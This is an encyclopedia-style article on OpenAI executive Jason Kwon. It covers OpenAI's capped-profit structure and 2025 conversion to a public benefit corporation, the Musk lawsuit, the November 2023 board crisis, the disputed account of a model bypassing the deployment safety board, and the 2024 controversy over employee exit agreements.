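# Jason Kwon at OpenAI: company structure, the 2023 board crisis, employee exit agreements and AI safety

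## Kwon's posts at OpenAI and the capped-profit company he advised

Jason Kwon is a lawyer and the chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He joined in 2021 as general counsel, the company's chief in-house lawyer, and took his current job in mid-2023. OpenAI was then an unusual business, controlled by a charity and funded by investors who had accepted a limit on their profits.

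Kwon is connected to three disputes about OpenAI. In November 2023 the charity's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, which led to a dispute over the directors' duties to the business and to its mission. In May 2024 OpenAI was criticized for the contracts it had asked departing employees to sign, and Kwon had signed some of the paperwork. He has also spoken for OpenAI on safety and regulation, where critics question how far the company's assurances can be trusted. Dates and job titles matter in these disputes because a general counsel is responsible for a company's contracts in a way that a strategy officer is not.

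### Career and dates of office

Early in his career Kwon worked as a software engineer and product manager. According to a speaker biography from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, he has a bachelor's degree from Georgetown and a law degree from Berkeley, and was an associate at the law firm Goodwin. He was later assistant general counsel at the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and general counsel of YC Continuity, an investment fund of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Legal Dive, a trade publication for in-house lawyers, reports that he was also general counsel of ZeroDown, a real-estate start-up. Two of these employers had links with OpenAI, because Altman had been president of Y Combinator and Khosla Ventures was one of the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

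Legal Dive also reported that in 2023 Kwon became chief strategy officer and his deputy, Che Chang, succeeded him as general counsel. The article describes the promotion as recent, and treats a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and a copyright suit by the comedian Sarah Silverman as equally recent. Both became public in July 2023, so the change happened in July or very close to it, though the exact day is uncertain.

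Kwon had therefore stopped being general counsel about four months before the board dismissed Altman and about ten months before the dispute over exit agreements. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit and the 2025 restructuring also came after he left that post. These dates do not establish who was responsible for what, because a contract can stay in force long after the lawyer who approved it leaves the job.

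The new title did not take Kwon away from legal work permanently. According to GASA's biography, the most recent account of his job, he is in charge of policy, legal, risk, social impact research, international, marketing and communications work. An earlier biography from Stanford Law School lists "people", meaning personnel, instead of marketing and communications. The GASA list is already partly out of date, because in November 2026 OpenAI hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, to run its global communications from early December. She was to report to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, according to *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (Forlini, 2026). Her post also covers the corporate brand, social media and partnerships, according to *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026), so it may include some of the marketing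 as well.

### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, more than donors would give. To raise this money, OpenAI (2019) announced a new company that March, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

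The arrangement grew more complicated over time. *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) describes it as of September 2025, shortly before OpenAI replaced it.

| Entity | What it was | Place in the structure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity, under the nonprofit board | Owned and controlled OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The controlling company | Managed the operating company for the charity |
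| The holding company | A pool for the interests of the charity, employees and investors | Owned most of the operating company |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | The operating company, with capped profits | Ran the business; Microsoft had a minority economic interest |

Investors and staff could hold a large claim on OpenAI's profits without having any say over management. In an ordinary business, whoever holds most of the shares can usually choose the directors. At OpenAI, the power to manage belonged to OpenAI GP LLC, which the nonprofit wholly owned. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting any investor.

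The board also had the unusual power to decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licences ran only up to that point. Crouse adds that the two companies may have settled on a more commercial test for their contract, a product that generates $100 billion in profits.

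OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In the example TechCrunch used when OpenAI announced the plan, an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

- If the stake earned $800 million, the investor kept all of it and the charity received nothing from that stake.
- If it earned $1.5 billion, the investor kept $1 billion and the charity received $500 million.
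- If it earned $100 billion, the investor still kept $1 billion, now only 1 percent of the total, and the charity received $99 billion.

So the cap had no effect unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. OpenAI's founders thought this might happen and designed for it.

The 100-fold figure applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated each investor's limit separately and expected the multiples to fall as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that later backers would have different caps and that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the first round. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a later forum post, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was by then in single digits. It also cites 2023 press reports of a rule that would raise caps by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate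 a cap doubles in about four years, which would have considerably weakened the promise to the charity.

Instead of ordinary shares, employees held profit participation units, which were claims on future profits. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* says the earliest investors and the employees were first in line for those profits. Microsoft then took most of the money until it had recovered its $13 billion, and continued to receive a share until it reached its own cap. Sacra gives a uniform 100-fold cap for everyone in the first group, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it negotiated caps individually, so the details are approximate at best. Units paid nothing until there were profits to share, and employees who wanted cash sooner had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranged. The holding company's documents also contained forfeiture clauses,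 which became central to the exit-agreement dispute.

All of these claims were subject to the rule that the mission came before profit. OpenAI LP owed its fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, first to the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the company's published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake, and OpenAI printed the warning in a large purple box at the front of the paperwork. The later operating agreement kept the rule. Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition of lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees, quotes the agreement's central clause, which says the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did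 could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

### What Kwon inherited

Nearly all of this structure was in place two years before Kwon arrived, so he deserves neither credit nor blame for the design. The charity's control, the caps, the mission clause and the voting rule all appear in the March 2019 announcement, published under the names of Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist.

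While Kwon was general counsel, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022 and Microsoft made a further multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023. A general counsel would normally work on a deal of that size, so Kwon probably did. But Legal Dive, which covers his time in the post, mentions no contract that he drafted or negotiated, and neither Crouse nor Sacra links him to the Microsoft terms.

Kwon was also OpenAI's chief lawyer when Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Altman told the senators that the company's structure kept it focused on its long-term mission, and he listed the safeguards: control by the charity, directors with a duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, binding caps on profit, and AGI reserved for the charity to govern. This was OpenAI's official account of itself at the time.

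### The argument over the structure

The 2019 capped-profit design was an attempt to raise more capital without obliging OpenAI's directors to look after shareholders. As a pure nonprofit, OpenAI had raised $130.5 million, which was small compared with the cost of training large AI models. It could have raised much more as an ordinary company, but its directors would then have had that obligation to shareholders, and the founders had set OpenAI up specifically to keep anyone with such an obligation from controlling AGI.

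Not For Private Gain, an April 2025 letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, made the legal part of this case. Its signatories included the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The directors of a charity owe a duty to the public it serves, and the two attorneys general can enforce that duty in court. An ordinary company has no such outside enforcer. On this view, the structure mattered less because of its caps than because a public official could step in if the directors put profit first.

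OpenAI later argued against the capped-profit structure. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, published in late 2024, the company said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity. Its lawyers added in a court filing that every significant competitor could offer recruits ordinary shares. Some recent investors had reserved the right to take their money back, with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure. In May 2025, Altman added that a capped-profit structure had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but made less sense with many strong companies in the field.

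A different complaint was that the structure had never restrained OpenAI much. TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some observers expected it to end up like any other AI start-up, and they had a fair point, since investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. Parr, who had helped separate a company from a nonprofit elsewhere, wrote *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit* after the 2023 crisis. Parr recommended two separate boards, with the nonprofit keeping influence over the business but not control.

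OpenAI's argument that it needed capital is serious, and the investors' conditions show that the pressure was real. But it is an argument only against the caps. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why simpler shares required the charity to give up control, and that the structure was always meant to put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI confirmed at least the first point in May 2025, when it dropped its plan to remove the charity's control but kept its plan to remove the caps.

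### The public benefit corporation of 2025

The new structure took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company with ordinary shares whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. At the closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Any shares OpenAI has issued since then will have diluted those stakes.

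The Foundation valued its 26 percent stake at about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the shares and the warrant were together worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025.

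Whether the charity got a good deal depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Under the old terms the charity was paid last, so moderate success would have brought it little and enormous success would have brought it nearly everything. It now gets its proportion of every increase in value from the start. The returns of the investor with $10 million in the earlier example are no longer capped, so if the stake grows to $100 billion, the investor keeps the $99 billion that the charity would once have received. The warrant makes up for some of that loss. Someone who took the founders' original expectations literally would think the charity had sold its most valuable asset.

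The effect on control is harder to judge. In a second letter, written in May 2025 before the final terms were public, Not For Private Gain warned that a PBC's directors need only balance the mission against profit, that only large shareholders can sue to enforce the public purpose, and that no such suit had been reported in Delaware. The coalition also worried that the charity might lack the power to remove directors, but under the final terms the Foundation appoints every member of the Group's board and can replace them at any time. OpenAI's published summary of the directors' duty refers to advancing the mission and considering the interests of all stakeholders, which is weaker wording than the old clause that put the mission above profit.

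The Foundation's board is a weak check on the Group, whatever its formal powers, because it is largely supervising itself. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* observed that the two boards were almost identical and that their members largely deferred to Altman. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety and security committee and sits on the Group's board only as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised to move a second director to the same position within a year.

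### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, asked the courts to settle the question. He sued in a California state court in February 2024 and then in federal court that August, naming Altman, Brockman and the company among the defendants. He alleged that they had broken OpenAI's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety, and had misused the roughly $44 million he gave between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI countersued, alleging that Musk was trying to slow down a rival for his own benefit. In May 2025 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, dismissed the claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but allowed the fraud and unjust enrichment claims to proceed. Shortly before the trial, Musk asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman from its board.

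On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its founding promises, whether the 2025 restructuring was good for the charity, or whether any director had failed in a duty to the mission. It is also not evidence about the safety of OpenAI's technology, because Gonzalez Rogers had ruled the danger of human extinction from AI outside the scope of the trial.

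## The November 2023 board crisis and the dispute over the directors' duty

In November 2023, OpenAI's executives and directors argued about the board's duties to the business and to the mission. Several of them later testified about the dispute in Musk's lawsuit.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Talks about Altman's return failed over the weekend, and on Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had threatened to follow him there unless the board resigned. The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, and by 22 November Altman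 was chief executive again. Kwon was chief strategy officer throughout the crisis.

### What Kwon and Toner said

The New York Times reconstructed these events in December 2023 from interviews with more than 25 people, in an article that also appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. On the Friday afternoon the directors called about 15 executives, who had crowded into a conference room at OpenAI's offices. The directors said Altman had lied to them but that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Kwon told the directors they were breaching their fiduciary duty: "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die." Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, replied: "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." The executives said they would all leave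 unless the board resigned that night.

Two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting reported Kwon's words. Sutskever, one of the four directors, later confirmed the substance of the exchange under oath. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken on 1 October 2025, he recalled the executives saying that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He did not single out Kwon. He said Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent, though she put it even more directly than his paraphrase.

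She said "could be", but the staff letter of 20 November quoted the directors as saying that the company's destruction "would be" consistent with the mission. "Could be" is a claim about the limits of a director's duty, while "would be" sounds like a judgment that OpenAI ought to collapse. Kwon was among the first people named on the letter, according to a footnote in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). The day before the letter, Bloomberg News had reported that he, Murati and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, were pressing for a new board.

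Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced after the Sam* that Toner told the Wall Street Journal about a separate conversation, in which she said an OpenAI lawyer tried to pressure her. According to Toner, the lawyer said that Altman's dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic. The argument is close to Kwon's, and Kwon is a lawyer, but neither Toner nor Robison names the person. OpenAI had other lawyers, and Kwon's job by then was strategy.

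### Whom the directors served

At most start-ups, few people would have disputed Kwon's point. The board of a venture-backed company answers to its stockholders, as Fan and Nguyen explain, and stockholders do not want it to collapse over a management quarrel. But Toner and her colleagues were directors of a charity, which had no stockholders.

OpenAI's charity was a Delaware corporation. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the people who control a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets. Both sides of the dispute can find support in this. The charity's main assets were its control of the operating company and its claim on profits above the caps, so the directors had to take the risk of losing them seriously. But a charity holds assets to pursue its goals, so the goals should come first if the two conflict.

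OpenAI's investors had also signed an agreement that put the mission ahead of their returns. The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, says that the organization's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI's founders had therefore considered a case in which the company should give up its own commercial position. OpenAI still describes itself in these terms when it suits its case. In its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had had "one mission" since 2015, to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity.

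Taken literally, then, Kwon's statement was too strong, because the directors had no absolute duty to keep the company alive. The version Sutskever remembered is much harder to answer because it rests on the mission itself, and a charity with no researchers or models could do little about AGI. The same Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have the influence it wants, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

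If 700 people had left for Microsoft, they would have continued much the same research inside an ordinary listed company, with no charity overseeing them and no mission clause. Someone who worried about commercial pressure on AI development had good reason to think this worse than Altman's return. Murati, who had serious complaints about Altman, testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026).

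In the directors' defence, the people warning of the danger were partly causing it. The executives had said they would leave, and Kwon then signed a letter repeating the threat. Many employees also had money at stake, since a pending tender offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If directors must give way whenever staff threaten to leave, a charity can never dismiss a popular chief executive and has only formal control of the company.

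Dismissal was also one of the few powers the directors had. They did not run OpenAI, and they depended on Altman to tell them what was happening there. Fortune (2024) quotes Toner as saying that Altman had made their job very difficult for years by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright. Shivon Zilis, a former director who now works for Musk's company Neuralink, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to them. If these accounts are accurate, the directors could not have enforced the mission while Altman stayed in his post.

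The directors also reportedly considered a deal that would have ended OpenAI as an independent company. Sutskever testified that over that weekend they discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would have taken over. He did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy with the idea, but recalled that the other directors were a lot more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks were extremely brief and ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger might have preserved the research and some form of safety mission without preserving OpenAI, which is one way Toner's remark could have made sense in practice. This account is one participant's memory of a few hurried calls, given two years later.

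By Monday Sutskever had changed sides and signed the staff letter. He later said of Toner's remark that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which the company's destruction would serve the mission, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no. This view seems about right, and it is consistent with both Toner's reading of the duty and Kwon's reading of the situation. The directors seem to have partly agreed, since by Saturday morning two of them were asking Altman to help stabilize the company. Toner said the dismissal had been meant to strengthen OpenAI.

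The lawyer's claim that Toner had to resign at once is much weaker. Directors who see their organization in danger may have to reconsider, but they can also explain themselves, negotiate or find a different chief executive, and the board tried at least the last two. No court has ruled on the point.

### How the board reached its decision

Kwon and Toner disagreed about the directors' duty of loyalty, meaning whose interests they had to serve. Directors also have a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they act, and the board is easier to criticize on that duty.

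OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director without warning or a formal meeting. Several departures earlier in 2023 had cut the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman.

The case against Altman was long but poorly verified. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request and sent it to them using a form of disappearing email. The memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He had not checked several of her claims with the people they concerned, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. He also did not recall the directors discussing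 whether to speak to those people. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

The directors then struggled to defend their decision, even to colleagues who might have been sympathetic. An outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said publicly. Murati pressed them for a fuller justification, and when Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious, the lead independent director, Adam D'Angelo, said no. At the trial, Sutskever still supported the dismissal but said the board had taken "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The article also reports Nadella's testimony that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors for the board that would follow Altman's return, and vetoed at least two. Nadella called this input suggestions,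 but it was considerable influence for an investor with no formal say in who governed the charity.

### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal, Altman gave up his seat on the board and agreed to an independent investigation. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

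OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, and that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted quickly, without first telling key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

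Those last two findings are compatible, because a board may be entitled to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. This is probably true of most dismissals. The findings support the directors on their authority and their honesty about their motives, but support the directors' critics on the process. The published summary does not cover whether the directors could have let OpenAI fail, which was the question that divided Kwon and Toner.

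The review also has limits as evidence. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the inquiry into whether Altman should have been fired, had joined the board through the settlement that brought him back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge it. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the inquiry had produced no written report, which surprised many employees. Outsiders have only the committee's summary, so they cannot see how the lawyers weighed any particular allegation, including one that involved Kwon.

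### Murati, Kwon and the deployment safety board

The allegation concerned the deployment safety board (DSB), the internal body that reviewed OpenAI's models before release. It was a fairly informal check. Toner testified that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

On 6 May 2026 the jury watched Murati's video deposition. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), also written for The Verge, gives the fullest account. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. A lawyer asked whether she understood Altman to have been telling the truth, and she answered "No". She said she had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", so she had the model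 go through the DSB as a precaution. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) repeats the main claim but relies on The Verge for it, so it is not independent corroboration.

On this account, Kwon did nothing wrong. His answer contradicted his chief executive's, and the model was reviewed. Peters does not report what Kwon told Murati, only that it differed from what Altman said.

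Sutskever had included the same episode in his memo, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". His screenshots for that section came from Murati and he had not spoken to Kwon, so he was not a second witness to the episode. Under questioning he said that he did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, and that he had once thought he knew Altman's position on the matter but had since realized he knew it only second-hand. Before or after they voted, the directors could have asked Kwon himself, who was on the other end of their call on 17 November.

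The model was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. Peters does not specify which of OpenAI's GPT models it was, but OpenAI's lawyer named GPT-4 Turbo when she questioned Sutskever about this part of his memo. OpenAI announced that model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the dismissal.

That date casts doubt on the description of Kwon as general counsel at the time. He had handed over that post in or around July, so if the conversation took place in the weeks before the launch, he was already chief strategy officer. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure of Kwon's title, and Sutskever could not remember it. A conversation in the first half of the year would fit the older title, but it would be early for a decision about a November release. The timing has some bearing on Altman's honesty, because Che Chang was general counsel by the autumn. Altman might have been repeating or misremembering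 something another lawyer had told him, though Murati evidently did not think so.

Neither Peters nor the Khaleej Times reports any reply to this claim from Altman or OpenAI, or any comment from Kwon. The closest thing to a defence is the lawyer's questioning of Sutskever, which suggested that Sutskever had accused Altman without knowing whether Altman had opposed the review. Altman testified on 12 May and had to answer broader claims that he was a habitual liar, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial that he's a prolific* (2026).

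A similar story about Altman and safety approvals, in which Kwon has no known part, is easy to confuse with this one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, dates it to the winter of 2022. Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

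Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", which fits WilmerHale's finding that the directors had acted over trust, not product safety. She also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. When Kwon told the directors they were failing in their duty, he may have known that Altman had misreported his advice and reasoned as Murati did. It is equally possible that Murati never told Kwon what Altman had said.

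## The exit agreements: what they said, who answered for them and how they were changed

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI was in a second public dispute, over its exit agreements. On 17 May 2024, the news site Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kwon's part in this dispute is better documented than his part in the board crisis, because he signed one of the documents and later accepted some of the blame.

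### How the documents worked together

The threat to employees' equity came from the rules of Aestas, the holding company through which they owned their units. Section 7.5(c) of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a general release, a contract giving up any legal claims against the company. Otherwise, the employee's units, even vested ones, would be "cancelled and reduced to zero". The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI add other promises to the form, though the section itself did not mention criticism of OpenAI.

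OpenAI used that freedom in the release it gave to departing staff (OpenAI, 2024), in which the employee also agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This clause had no end date, and OpenAI did not promise in return not to disparage the employee. Another paragraph required the employee to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Vox's first report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, went further and said that even acknowledging the agreement's existence would violate it.

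If OpenAI established a breach, it could recover the employee's vested units and its legal costs. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that employees who criticized the company would lose all their vested equity. This overstated how automatic the penalty was, though few people would have wanted to test it. In return for these promises, the employee only got to keep units that had already vested.

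| Document | Who signed for OpenAI | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Holding-company agreement, 10 April 2023 | Altman | Made vested units depend on a release within 60 days, and let the company choose who could sell |
| Separation letter, 2024 | Diane Yoon, head of personnel, and Kwon | Notified the employee of the 60-day condition |
| General release, 2024 | Brad Lightcap | Added the non-disparagement and secrecy clauses |

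The release also became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. In the papers Vox reviewed, two former employees asked for more time. One wanted another week to study the documents, and an OpenAI representative replied that the company needed a signature within seven days. The other asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect the equity, but assured that "we're just doing things by the book". The holding-company agreement allowed 60 days, so OpenAI had added the shorter limit itself. An employee who missed it would have needed a new copy of the release, and had no guarantee of getting one.

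The holding-company agreement gave OpenAI other powers over former staff. Its managing company, OpenAI GP LLC, decided who could take part in a tender offer, when, and at what price. If it judged in good faith that someone's membership would be materially adverse to the company, it could remove them as a member and cancel their units. It could also buy out a former employee at any time for "Fair Market Value". This last power alarmed employees because, as CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported, they had told the tax authorities that their units were worth $0 when granted. A value of zero on the grant date would not normally determine the price years later, but employees had asked OpenAI to reassure them and some were still waiting.

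### An employee with $2 million of vested units

Consider an invented engineer, Dana, who leaves OpenAI on 1 March 2024 with vested units worth $2 million.

If Dana signs the release by 8 March, she keeps her units but gains nothing new. She can probably sell them in the next tender offer. In at least two earlier offers, OpenAI let former employees sell up to $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current staff, so she could sell all her units in one round. But if she publishes an article attacking OpenAI's safety testing while she still holds the units, OpenAI can take her to private arbitration and try to recover them.

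If she refuses and OpenAI applies the agreement as written, her units become worthless after 30 April. The cancellation is backdated to the day she left, and she must return any profits the company has paid her since then.

OpenAI says it never did this to anyone, so suppose instead that it lets Dana keep her units but excludes her from the tender offers. She still has $2 million on paper, but she cannot sell to an outside buyer without the company's consent, and OpenAI has publicly warned that unauthorized transfers may invalidate the equity. OpenAI could truthfully tell reporters that it had taken nothing from her, but she would have to wait for it to distribute profits, list on a stock exchange or change its mind about letting her sell.

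Dana might not have been poorer in the long run for being excluded. OpenAI's valuation rose almost sixfold between early 2024 and October 2025, and the units she could not sell might have risen with it. But she could not have known that in March 2024, and she might have needed a deposit for a house or not wanted most of her savings in a company she had just left because she distrusted it.

One former employee did receive this threat. According to Vox, he declined the first agreement and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then sent papers that replaced the warning about cancellation with one about sales: anyone who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Vox could not establish who had authorized the change. In June 2024 a spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible current and former employees" had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed. If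 so, OpenAI had not carried out the threat. But OpenAI also decided who was eligible, which made the statement less reassuring.

### What Altman and Kwon said

Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

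Kwon gave his account in a message to staff, which someone leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019 and said the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. Windows Central's *ChatGPT4o may have 5 new voices* reported that Altman and Kwon had denied the allegations, which is a poor description of Kwon's message.

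It is less clear what the team had "caught". The staff who processed resignations must have known about the condition, because they were quoting it to people that spring. Kwon more likely meant that someone with the authority to change the provision had finally recognized it as a problem. Vox quoted only two sentences of his message, and in them he did not say when he first learned of the provision.

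### What the signatures prove

On 22 May Vox published documents that made both accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed a separation letter telling the employee that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Altman had signed the holding-company agreement, which contained the rule. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know about it.

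A signature shows that someone approved a document, or at least let their name go on it, but not that they read every clause or understood how colleagues would use it. Altman signed a long legal agreement with the forfeiture clause on page 51. He signed it three times, once for the managing company and twice on behalf of the holding company's members. A chief executive could easily have relied on lawyers for a document like that, though it was still careless to sign away employees' earned pay without knowing it.

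Kwon's position is harder to defend on this point. The separation letter was short, and its fifth paragraph stated the 60-day condition in plain English. Kwon, a lawyer, signed for OpenAI GP LLC, which was ending the employee's membership of the holding company under the same letter, so the letter dealt directly with the employee's equity. He may have signed it as a routine form, but he almost certainly had the chance to notice the condition.

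Vox's copy is dated 2024, with the day and month blacked out, so Kwon must have signed it between January and 22 May of that year. He had been chief strategy officer for at least five months by then, yet the letter gives his title as general counsel. He may have kept the old title at the managing company, or OpenAI may not have updated its template, which would fit the idea that nobody was reading the form closely.

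The missing date matters because Kwon said his team found the problem around the second half of April. If he signed the letter before then, it is consistent with his explanation of an oversight, but if he signed it afterwards, he was still sending out a condition his own team had identified as wrong.

There is a case against Kwon even without that letter. He was general counsel for about two years while the provision was in force, including on 10 April 2023, when OpenAI restated the whole holding-company agreement and kept the provision. No published document shows that he drafted or reviewed section 7.5(c). But a company's chief lawyer is supposed to know what the company threatens to do to employees in its standard contracts, and a full restatement was an obvious time to check. In his defence, he had inherited the provision, and his team apparently found it before Vox wrote about it. "On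 me", which is almost what Altman said about himself, seems a fair description of Kwon's share of the responsibility, provided it is not taken to mean that he alone was at fault.

### How OpenAI changed the terms

OpenAI announced its first changes within a week. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from those they had already signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". On 23 May it wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Kwon apologized publicly for "the distress this has caused great people", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

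The exception for mutual clauses has some logic, because OpenAI had promised not to criticize the employee in exchange for the same promise, and the employee might have wanted to keep that arrangement. The standard release was one-sided, so the exception must have applied to people with different terms. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, but the company did not say how many remained bound. People who could negotiate their own terms were probably more senior than most and may have known more about the company's decisions.

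These promises did not address the company's control over equity sales. OpenAI changed its sales rules in June, after CNBC reported on them. Current and former employees would have the same sales limit, and people who had joined competitors could take part in the official offers, from which OpenAI had excluded them. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the forced buyout at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). Current staff would still come first if sellers offered more equity than investors wanted. The new rules did not cover "donation rounds", in which OpenAI had let current employees give equity to charity and claim the tax benefits.

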